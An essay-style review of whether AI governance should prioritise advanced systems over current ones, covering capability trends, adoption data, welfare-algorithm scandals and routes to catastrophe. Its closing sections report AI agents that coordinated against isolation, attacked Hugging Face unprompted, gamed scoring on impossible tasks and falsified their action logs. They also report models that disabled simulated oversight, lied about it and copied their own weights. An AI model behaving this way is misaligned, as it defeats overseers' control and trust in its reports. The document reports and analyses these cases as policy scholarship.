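# Whether worst-case harms justify governing advanced AI ahead of current systems

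## The question and the argument behind it

AI governance is the work of steering how people build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, standards, institutions and companies' internal rules. People in the field disagree about which systems to govern first. Some want policy to concentrate on advanced systems, meaning AI that is more capable than what is in use or at the edge of what exists. They argue that these systems will change society more and that their worst-case harms would be far greater. Others want policy to deal first with current systems, meaning AI already in public or commercial use, from simple scoring algorithms to the general-purpose models that companies have released. Still others reject the choice because they think much of the same work helps govern both.

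The dispute matters because it affects how governments spend limited time and money, and which companies take on legal duties. A legislature passes few technology laws in a session, and a committee that spends its year on licences for the largest models can't spend it on software that sorts job applicants. Regulators must also choose where to assign their staff. Rules for the most capable models would apply to the handful of firms that can afford to train them, while rules for current systems could apply to banks, hospitals, employers and public offices everywhere.

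Two cases illustrate what each side has in mind. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) describe how the Dutch tax administration wrongly accused families of fraud based on risk profiles it had made with AI, then pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty by demanding repayment. In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2018) posed a hypothetical case in which a leading lab sees a breakthrough coming and, with a big push, could have superhuman abilities in fields such as hacking, persuasion or AI research within six to 24 months. In this scenario, nobody knows which ability will arrive first or how to build the system safely, and governments have until then to decide what to do.

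### How the dispute arose

Dafoe's scenario comes from a research agenda he wrote at Oxford for what was then a very small field. He named four sources of catastrophe from advanced AI: totalitarian governments that nobody can dislodge, war between great powers, superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values, and a slow erosion of values as everyone adapts to fiercer competition. He cautioned in the preface that focusing on extreme risks did not necessarily mean they were probable or the most important. He focused on them because he was addressing scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already gave extreme stakes priority. He therefore mostly assumed in the preface the priority that is now in dispute, but he came closer to arguing for it in the abstract, where he claimed that the consequences of advanced AI could plausibly "dwarf other global concerns".

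Later definitions of the field are broader. In *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas defines it as the study and shaping of the norms, laws and institutions that affect "existing and future AI systems". Its purpose is to help the world choose a role for advanced AI and get through the transition. Maas includes research on today's systems wherever it holds lessons for later ones.

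The argument reached the general public in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes other researchers' objection that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and passed over harms the industry was already causing. In May, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside other societal ..." such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 professors of AI and a number of technology executives signed it, and Undark reported that the signatories also included a sitting member of Congress and a former state supreme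 court justice. The statement did not explicitly compare extinction risk with the harms of current AI.

In June, Nature responded to the May statement with an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editorial argued that talk of an all-powerful machine pushes nations to compete, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, called the editorial irresponsible. They wrote that people can worry about two things at once, and that no journal's editors had the expertise to rule out the larger danger. Brauner and Chan, who had helped draft the May statement and collect signatures for it, called the division between present and future harms a false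 dichotomy because the two share some causes.

The dispute resurfaced in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, a previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that AI was already doing harm and that a decade of doom talk had mainly made the leading companies richer and more powerful. In October, the science writer Philip Ball complained in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry had set the terms of the debate. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the industry, went further in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential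 Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), arguing that executives avoid discussing how unreliable their products are by marketing them as superintelligent, and that they lobby for self-regulation to escape liability under existing law.

Writers on the left take both sides of this question, so it does not simply divide left from right. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) told readers of The Nation, a magazine of the American left, to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Ten days later, in *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argued in Jacobin, another left-wing magazine, that nobody needs to wait for a future catastrophe when the damage is visible now. Supporters of regulation also disagree with each other. Gebru and Futrelle both want AI companies under tighter outside control, but they disagree about which danger makes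 that urgent.

### A line that moves

Part of the trouble is that "advanced" is a relative word. Dafoe explained in a footnote that he meant systems "substantially more capable (and dangerous) than existing (2018) systems". Five years later, people used GPT-4 as the reference point. One definition that Maas gathered in LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* counts a model as "frontier" if training it took at least about a tenth as much computation as training GPT-4. As of December 2026, ordinary consumer products are well ahead of GPT-4, so an official who put "advanced" systems first in 2023 was preparing for what are now current systems.

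Lawmakers have faced this problem before. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which it first defined as machines capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. As chips improved, officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade, but the controls still became steadily less effective.

A law can define the term as whichever models are currently most capable, but regulators must then keep updating the definition. Maas points to a worse fault, which is that a model can fall behind the frontier and no longer be covered, even though it is as dangerous as before. A law can instead name particular dangerous abilities, such as designing chemical weapons or finding vulnerabilities in critical software. That definition stays fixed, but someone has to devise tests that detect those abilities reliably, preferably before release. Some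 laws use a compute threshold as a proxy, covering models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

If this year's advanced system is next year's product, then much of the disagreement is about whether to write the rules before the product is released or after people have seen what it does.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Much of the literature speaks of "near-term" and "long-term" issues rather than current and advanced systems. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that this pair of labels mixes up four different questions:

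- **Capabilities:** is the concern with the AI of today or with something much more advanced?
- **Impacts:** do the effects on society come soon or far in the future?
- **Certainty:** do researchers understand the issue fairly well, or is it speculative?
- **Extremity:** does the work cover harms of every size, or only the very largest?

Each is a matter of degree, and writers switch between them without noticing. One 2017 definition that Prunkl and Whittlestone examined identifies near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how capable the AI is, so the two terms are not opposites.

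A scoring algorithm that a lender uses today relies on current, even old-fashioned, technology. If its errors keep falling on the same neighbourhoods, people there lose credit, then businesses and homes, and the gap could outlast the software by generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone raise this possibility, that injustices from current algorithms could have lasting and irreversible effects on inequality. Such a case is near-term by capability, long-term by impact, and somewhere in the middle on certainty, since an auditor can measure the bias now but can only forecast whether it will persist.

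The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are also out of date. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, proposed dropping "long-term". He noted that estimates of when AI might rival humanity for control were usually decades away as late as 2021, but often less than ten years away by 2024. Bristow and colleagues object to "near-term" because discrimination and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, and the word makes the people who work on them sound short-sighted.

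Loose labels have led people to misunderstand each other's arguments. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni tried to rebut the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had warned that superhuman AI might destroy humanity. Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon, as Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important it was to work on the problem now and how tractable it was, meaning how much a given amount of effort would reduce the harm.

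### The argument in five premises

The case for putting advanced systems first can be set out like this:

1. More capable AI systems affect society more.
2. The worst cases of more capable systems are worse.
3. Worst cases deserve heavy weight in policy, even when they are unlikely.
4. Action now can reduce those worst cases, and later may be too late.
5. Effort is limited, so some things must have priority.

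Therefore policy should put advanced systems ahead of current ones.

Premise 1 connects capability and societal impact, which are easy to confuse. Capability is what a system can do when someone tests it. Societal impact is its total effect on people and institutions, good and bad, and depends on how the system is used as well as on its capability. A crude formula that scores every benefit claim in a country has far more impact than a brilliant model kept inside a laboratory. Whether impact rises with capability is an empirical question.

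The same is mostly true of premise 2. A worst case is the most harmful outcome that is still possible, however unlikely. Greater capability might make it worse by giving people uplift, meaning more ability to do harm than their existing tools gave them. It might also lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrict or shut down a system that is acting against their interests. The outcomes that worry people most are catastrophes, meaning harm on the scale of a million deaths or more, or equivalent damage, though researchers set different thresholds. Existential risk is more severe still, and means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

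The argument turns to values in premise 3. The standard tool is expected loss, calculated by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results. By this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths counts the same as 1,000 certain deaths. Price and Connelly offer a similar rule of thumb, that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. They note that emergency rooms already work this way, testing many healthy people with mild chest pain to avoid sending a heart patient home. But someone who thinks policy should do the most for the people who are worst off now could accept every number in the calculation and still reject governing advanced AI first.

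Premise 4 is about tractability and timing. Brauner and Chan argue that even 20 years would be little time to build global institutions for AI. The AI researcher Andrew Ng took the opposite view in 2015, comparing worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Both sides can appeal to option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known, because early rules may preserve the chance to stop a dangerous project and waiting preserves the chance to write a better rule.

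Premise 5 is obviously true of one official's working week. It is less obvious for a whole field, because public alarm about advanced AI might attract money and attention that would not otherwise have gone to AI policy.

The argument needs all five premises. If nothing done today would make the worst case less likely, for example, then how bad it would be is no reason to spend today's budget on it. Even someone who finds each premise quite plausible should hesitate to accept all five together. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is about 33 percent. At 90 percent each, it is about 59 percent. These figures are only a rough guide, because the premises are not really independent: the first two both depend on what capability does. If a premise fails, the conclusion might still be right, but it would need a different argument.

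Whether the argument succeeds also depends on how much priority its conclusion gives advanced systems. On a modest reading, they should get a protected share of staff, money and legislative time, larger than the harm they have done so far would justify. Dafoe recommended something like this in a 2020 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he called for a "broad and diverse portfolio" of work and added that a portfolio still requires prioritization. On an ambitious reading, advanced systems should get nearly all the effort. The five premises do not support that conclusion by themselves, because they do not address how the benefit of additional effort changes as one side receives more of it. A defender of the ambitious reading would have to show that the hundredth official assigned to advanced systems does more good than the first official assigned to check the software in a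 tax office.

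## Whether more capable systems affect society more

Capability is only one part of a system's societal impact, though the first premise sounds almost obvious because a more capable system can be used for more things. Impact also depends on how many people and organisations use the system, how much it may do without a person's approval, and how well the institutions around it catch and correct its errors. As a rough model, these factors multiply, so a very low value for one can cancel a high value for another.

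Capability, breadth of use, autonomy and institutions' ability to absorb errors can each change while the others stay the same. A crude benefits formula can be widely used despite having little capability, while a highly capable model can remain inside a laboratory. Autonomy can depend on settings, since the same coding model can propose changes for an engineer to approve or alter live software by itself. Institutions can also get better at absorbing errors that the technology keeps making. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of automated high-frequency trading, which seems to have contributed to the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast.

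### How fast capability is rising

The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR rates the difficulty of a task by the time a skilled person needs for it. It then runs a model on many tasks and fits a curve that relates the person's time, *t*, to the model's chance of success:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that when AI agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

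*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. At the older rate, the horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year, and at the newer rate about tenfold. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours, though on a newer and harder set of tasks. Even people close to the work have underestimated this growth. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, recalled predicting in January that the record would be around 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model raised the record from five hours to about 12, and Cotra judged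 the forecast much too conservative.

The trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A doubling also isn't a fixed amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

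The choice of tasks is a bigger problem for predicting social effects. Most of METR's tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The fair human comparison is a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who knows the project would be much quicker. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train models on them. METR's November tests also included work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but from a lower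 level.

Figures from inside the AI companies show the same unevenness. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI found its agents finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail three quarters of the time at complex coding for inference, the software that runs a trained model. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that forecasters have badly overrated AI at real work. At an 80 percent success rate, the time horizon Naam extrapolates from benchmarks is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. These multiples are uncertain, because Naam converts scores from a different index into METR's units, and critics have suggested that some of the internal tasks were impossible. But the direction of the gap fits METR's own warnings about clean tasks.

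### How far use and economic effects have followed

Use has grown more slowly, though estimates vary by source. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. According to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, the share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. The Bureau then widened its question from "producing goods or services" to any business function, so later figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives 17.3 percent for November 2025 and 24.6 percent for early October 2026 under the new wording. Use is much higher among large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated a recent average of 40.7 percent for firms with 250 or more employees, against 21 to 24 percent for firms with fewer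 than 50.

Other counts are higher because they measure something else. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September. That figure matches an index from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, but Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, notes that the index covers only payments in Ramp's own sample. Benaich also cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use somewhere in their organisation. More than a third of respondents worked at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, so the survey is weak evidence about the average firm.

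Many more US employees use AI occasionally than use it daily. Gallup's survey for the third quarter of 2026 found that 53 percent use it at work at least a few times a year but only 16 percent use it every day (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). Survey estimates for May 2026 suggest that workers spend 6.3 percent of all working hours using generative AI and that it saves them 2.2 percent (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). A much-cited estimate for August 2024 put use at between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of hours. If the two estimates are comparable, use has grown at least 1.8-fold in under two years and perhaps more than twelvefold, a range wide enough for either side to cite in its favor.

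Most firms report little effect from AI so far. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). They found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. In the Census Bureau's supplement for last winter, 95.7 percent of businesses reported that AI had not changed their total employment, and the rest split almost evenly between growth and cuts. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37 percent.

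METR's measure is growing about tenfold a year, while the Census measure of use grew by about two fifths in eleven months. This comparison has limits. A share of firms can't exceed 100 percent and a task length has no ceiling, so the two measures would diverge even if AI were transforming every firm that used it. The executives were also looking back over years in which the models were far weaker than today's. And questions about profit and headcount would miss most of the harm that worries people, such as a fraud that AI made easier or a family that wrongly lost its income. The gap does show that capability can rise enormously over a year or two without a matching rise in ordinary economic effects, so a forecast of this year's effect on employment based on last year's benchmark scores would have been badly wrong.

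### Why better models might take decades to matter

Narayanan and Kapoor offer an explanation for this gap, which they expect to last. They separate stages that people tend to run together. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, and companies build applications on them. People and firms then adopt the applications, and their use gradually spreads through society, a process called diffusion. Benchmarks measure the methods, but the effects on society come only at the end of the process, and each stage has what Narayanan and Kapoor call speed limits.

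"AI as Normal Technology" argues that people adopt AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. An earlier paper, "Against Predictive Optimization", collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and none used anything like a modern language model. "AI as Normal Technology" attributes this largely to safety, because complex models fail in ways that testing misses. For example, the health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results relied partly on doctors having already suspected an infection.

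In less dangerous settings, the limit is how fast organisations change. Factory owners who bought electric motors saw little benefit for decades, until they redesigned whole buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Much of a firm's knowledge is also unwritten, so developers have to learn it on site, sector by sector. Where errors do serious damage, a system can't learn by making millions of them. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only hours of play against itself to surpass every human at chess. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because engineers could extend each round of driving on public roads only as far as safety allowed.

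Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that the large economic and social effects of AI will arrive over decades, even if methods improve arbitrarily fast. The part about fast progress depends on a further claim, that benefits and risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it. They exclude military AI from the analysis.

### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over its own development. Its paper *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters, although the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it installs a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can get a second opinion from ChatGPT just by typing. The paper cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT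 for clinical decisions, and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. A general-purpose system that takes instructions in plain language needs little setup, so people bring it to work without asking permission.

The group also rejects hours of use as a measure of importance. In 2025, reporters noticed that President Trump's tariff rates resembled the results of a formula that popular chatbots suggested when asked. The government denied using a chatbot. If a staff member did use one, a chat lasting only minutes might have affected world trade.

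In the group's forecast, AI companies, the government and the military matter far more than other adopters. The companies face little regulation and know their own products better than anyone, so little stops them from using each new model to build the next. The group also questions limits on how fast AI can learn, noting that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Self-driving cars have needed decades because today's AI learns less from each example than people do, and the group sees no reason why that should stay true. It agrees that progress will be continuous, but thinks it could still be frighteningly fast.

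The two sides cite evidence about different uses of AI. Nearly all the quick adoption in the reply is of people consulting AI and then deciding for themselves, so the AI is widely used but has little autonomy. The slow cases in *AI as Normal Technology* mostly concern systems that make or drive consequential decisions. Millions of doctors may well consult chatbots years before any hospital lets one prescribe.

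### What 2026 has borne out

For the economy as a whole, the surveys support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, American workers were using generative AI for about a sixteenth of their working hours, and most firms reported no change in productivity or jobs. METR's results on judgment also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that the tasks easiest to measure are the least like professional work.

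Inside the AI companies, events have gone more as the AI Futures Project expected. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company's coding agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, although people still chose the priorities and judged the results. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to three times. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders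 can't check the estimate properly.

If the estimate is about right, it weakens some economists' argument that extra research labour would achieve little without more computing power for experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a doubling from extra labour rules out the strong versions of this argument, but leaves open the possibility that a shortage of computing power will slow progress later.

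The diffusion argument is compatible with all of this, because it allows for arbitrarily fast progress in methods. But the disagreement shifts to whether a few early adopters can change society before everyone else catches up. The surveys can't settle that, because they weight an AI company the same as any other firm of its size. Both sides also lack evidence on military use, which one leaves out and the other treats as central.

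### Two weak systems that did great harm

Some of the worst documented harms from automated decisions came from systems with very little capability, which is a more awkward problem than slow diffusion for the premise that more capable systems affect society more.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to identify welfare recipients who had been overpaid. Officials took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. These averages are wrong for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaging assigns the student A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 on benefits, so the student wrongly appears to have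 been overpaid. People who received debt letters then had to disprove the figure themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old.

Before automation, staff had checked such mismatches by hand. At its height the scheme sent out about 20,000 notices a week, roughly as many as the department had handled in a year before. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

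The technology in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal was somewhat more advanced. From 2013 the tax administration used a model that learned from past cases to score benefit claims for risk, and officials reviewed the claims with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor and that the reviewing officials were not told why a claim had scored high. The tax administration's strict reading of the law then ruined families. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost parents the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros over several years. Parents labelled as fraudsters could not get an ordinary repayment plan. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000,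 and the total cost of redress is more than €5 billion.

The model was only partly to blame. Wrongful claims for repayment began years before 2013, and investigators pursued whole groups of parents because they had used the same childminding agency. With a fairer repayment rule, the same scores would have led to some irritating letters. Averaging was more clearly to blame in Robodebt, since it was the core of the scheme, but the damage also depended on a government that ignored the law and put the burden of proof on people with little money and no easy way to contest the claim.

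A more capable system might have done less harm in either country, depending on what officials wanted from it. A current language model could probably spot the flaw in Robodebt's income averaging if someone asked it to, but it could also write more persuasive demands for repayment, and write them faster.

### When capability predicts impact

Capability is a good guide to impact when a lack of ability was what prevented a use. No software of the 2010s could draft a passable legal memo or discuss a patient's treatment, so nobody used software for these tasks. Once models could do them, people started using them within a few years, often without their employers' help. Capability also increases impact indirectly, because better systems attract more users and people give more freedom to a system that rarely fails. This is probably the best argument that more capable systems affect society more,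 and it makes the claim reasonable as a long-run tendency.

Capability is a poor guide to harm when a system's operator already has power over people who can't go elsewhere. The harm then depends on how many people the operator has records on, how much it can take from them and how hard it is to appeal. A regulator who inspected systems in order of capability would have reached Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, last. Even if the premise that more capable systems affect society more correctly predicts which decade will see the larger effects, officials can't use it to decide which system in use today needs attention first.

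Widespread adoption matters much less when a single user or laboratory could use a new ability to do extreme harm. Surveys of businesses and workers give almost no evidence for or against that possibility.

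## How greater capability changes the worst case

One can test the second premise, that more capable systems could do more harm in the worst case, by following the steps from a new ability to mass harm and checking which of them AI can already carry out.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warned that more capable and more autonomous AI could lead to large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control. AI then had limited autonomy, but companies were working to increase it. Like Brauner and Chan, Bengio and colleagues rejected a choice between addressing these dangers and addressing existing harms.

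Much more evidence was available by February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed it with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. Kapoor was among the writers and Narayanan was a senior adviser, so the review did not come only from people who expect AI to transform society quickly. Events since July have made some of its findings out of date.

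Four routes to mass harm recur in this literature: deliberate misuse, especially in biology and cybersecurity; loss of control; AI that speeds up the development of its successors; and concentration of power.

### Misuse in biology

A person who wants to start an epidemic has to obtain a pathogen, produce enough of it and release it, without getting caught or falling ill first. General-purpose models could help by explaining laboratory procedures and diagnosing mistakes. Specialised biological models can propose new designs for proteins and viruses.

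Most tests so far measure the quality of a model's advice. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Researchers test whether such advice makes a practical difference through uplift studies, which compare people who use a model with people who have only the internet. Bengio and colleagues report that early studies found little or no uplift, while a more recent one found that models without safeguards gave substantial help. The early studies were small, and researchers usually have to set harmless substitute tasks because the real ones could break national security laws or weapons treaties. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice.

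A would-be attacker with good advice from AI still needs equipment, regulated materials and laboratory skill, and some experts think these barriers remain high. Researchers have used a biological AI model to generate a heavily modified virus from scratch, but it infects bacteria, not people. AI-generated designs often fail in the laboratory.

Several defences could still stop or limit a biological attack after a model has given its advice. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests, health agencies can detect outbreaks earlier, and better ventilation and broad-spectrum antivirals would limit the spread. AI can also help develop vaccines. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that defence can keep up, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

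States and skilled teams could try to make such weapons without AI, so greater capability matters here largely because it could let more people try. Suppose one person in ten million would release a pandemic pathogen if they could. If 10,000 people have the skill, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about one in a thousand. If AI gives the skill to ten million people, the expected number who would do so is one. Researchers disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or makes existing experts more efficient. If it mainly helps experts, the number of possible attackers would grow much less, though each might be able to build something worse.

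### Misuse in cyberattack

A cyberattacker has to find a flaw, turn it into a working attack, get into a network and reach the target systems. To kill on a large scale, the attack would also have to disable a service such as electricity or water for longer than people could manage without it.

AI has become much better at the early steps of a cyberattack. In the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77 percent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work of an intrusion. Even so, when Bengio and colleagues published their review, there were no reports of a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish. Agents lost track of what they were doing and could not recover from simple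 errors.

That changed within five months. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it had intended to isolate from one another. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of these agents later joined a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without any person telling them to.

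Another result from the same month shows how the same skill can help defenders. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Working with one researcher, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took 60 hours and about $100,000 to find a way to halve HAWK's effective key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of an attack, so halving the strength of a 128-bit scheme would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

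HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, as PostQuantum.com (September 2026) reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Nobody had yet deployed HAWK, so discovering the weakness prevented harm. An attacker who found it after governments had adopted the scheme would have had strong reason to keep it secret.

Whether defenders benefit more than attackers depends partly on who looks for software flaws first and how quickly people can fix them. A software company can search its own code before releasing it, but a hospital or power company may be slow to install fixes. Bengio and colleagues add that defenders in critical sectors hesitate to use AI tools because there is no standard way to check the tools' quality, while attackers have no such worry. Some AI companies limit their most sensitive products to approved organisations, which gives defenders an advantage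 until similar models become freely available.

The main missing step is causing lasting damage. Breaking into a technology company falls far short of disabling a country's electricity supply and keeping engineers from restoring it. Backups, manual controls and separate networks could each stop an intrusion from becoming a catastrophe.

### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues describe three conditions that would all have to hold for people to lose control of an AI system. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it where it has enough access to do harm. The loss of control would begin with the system pursuing an unintended goal. It would then conceal what it was doing and gather money or computing power, until people's attempts to shut it down failed.

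Developers could build such a system by accident. They train models by rewarding results, but the reward can differ from what they wanted. In one experiment, feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human judges that it was right, without making it right more often. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old location instead of the coin.

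Laboratory tests have produced simple versions of some of the behaviour an AI would need to escape control. Models instructed to achieve a goal at all costs disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But in February Bengio and colleagues judged that current agents could not work independently for long enough to escape control.

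The Hugging Face attack weakened that reassurance. Many agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they searched for a way to get a passing score anyway. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' messages and written reasoning that the main aim was to learn how the scoring worked, and that agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their task. Agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small-scale.

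The investigation's three members spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse it. Still, the basic facts show that agents coordinated for days in ways their developer had neither intended nor prevented. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improve (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

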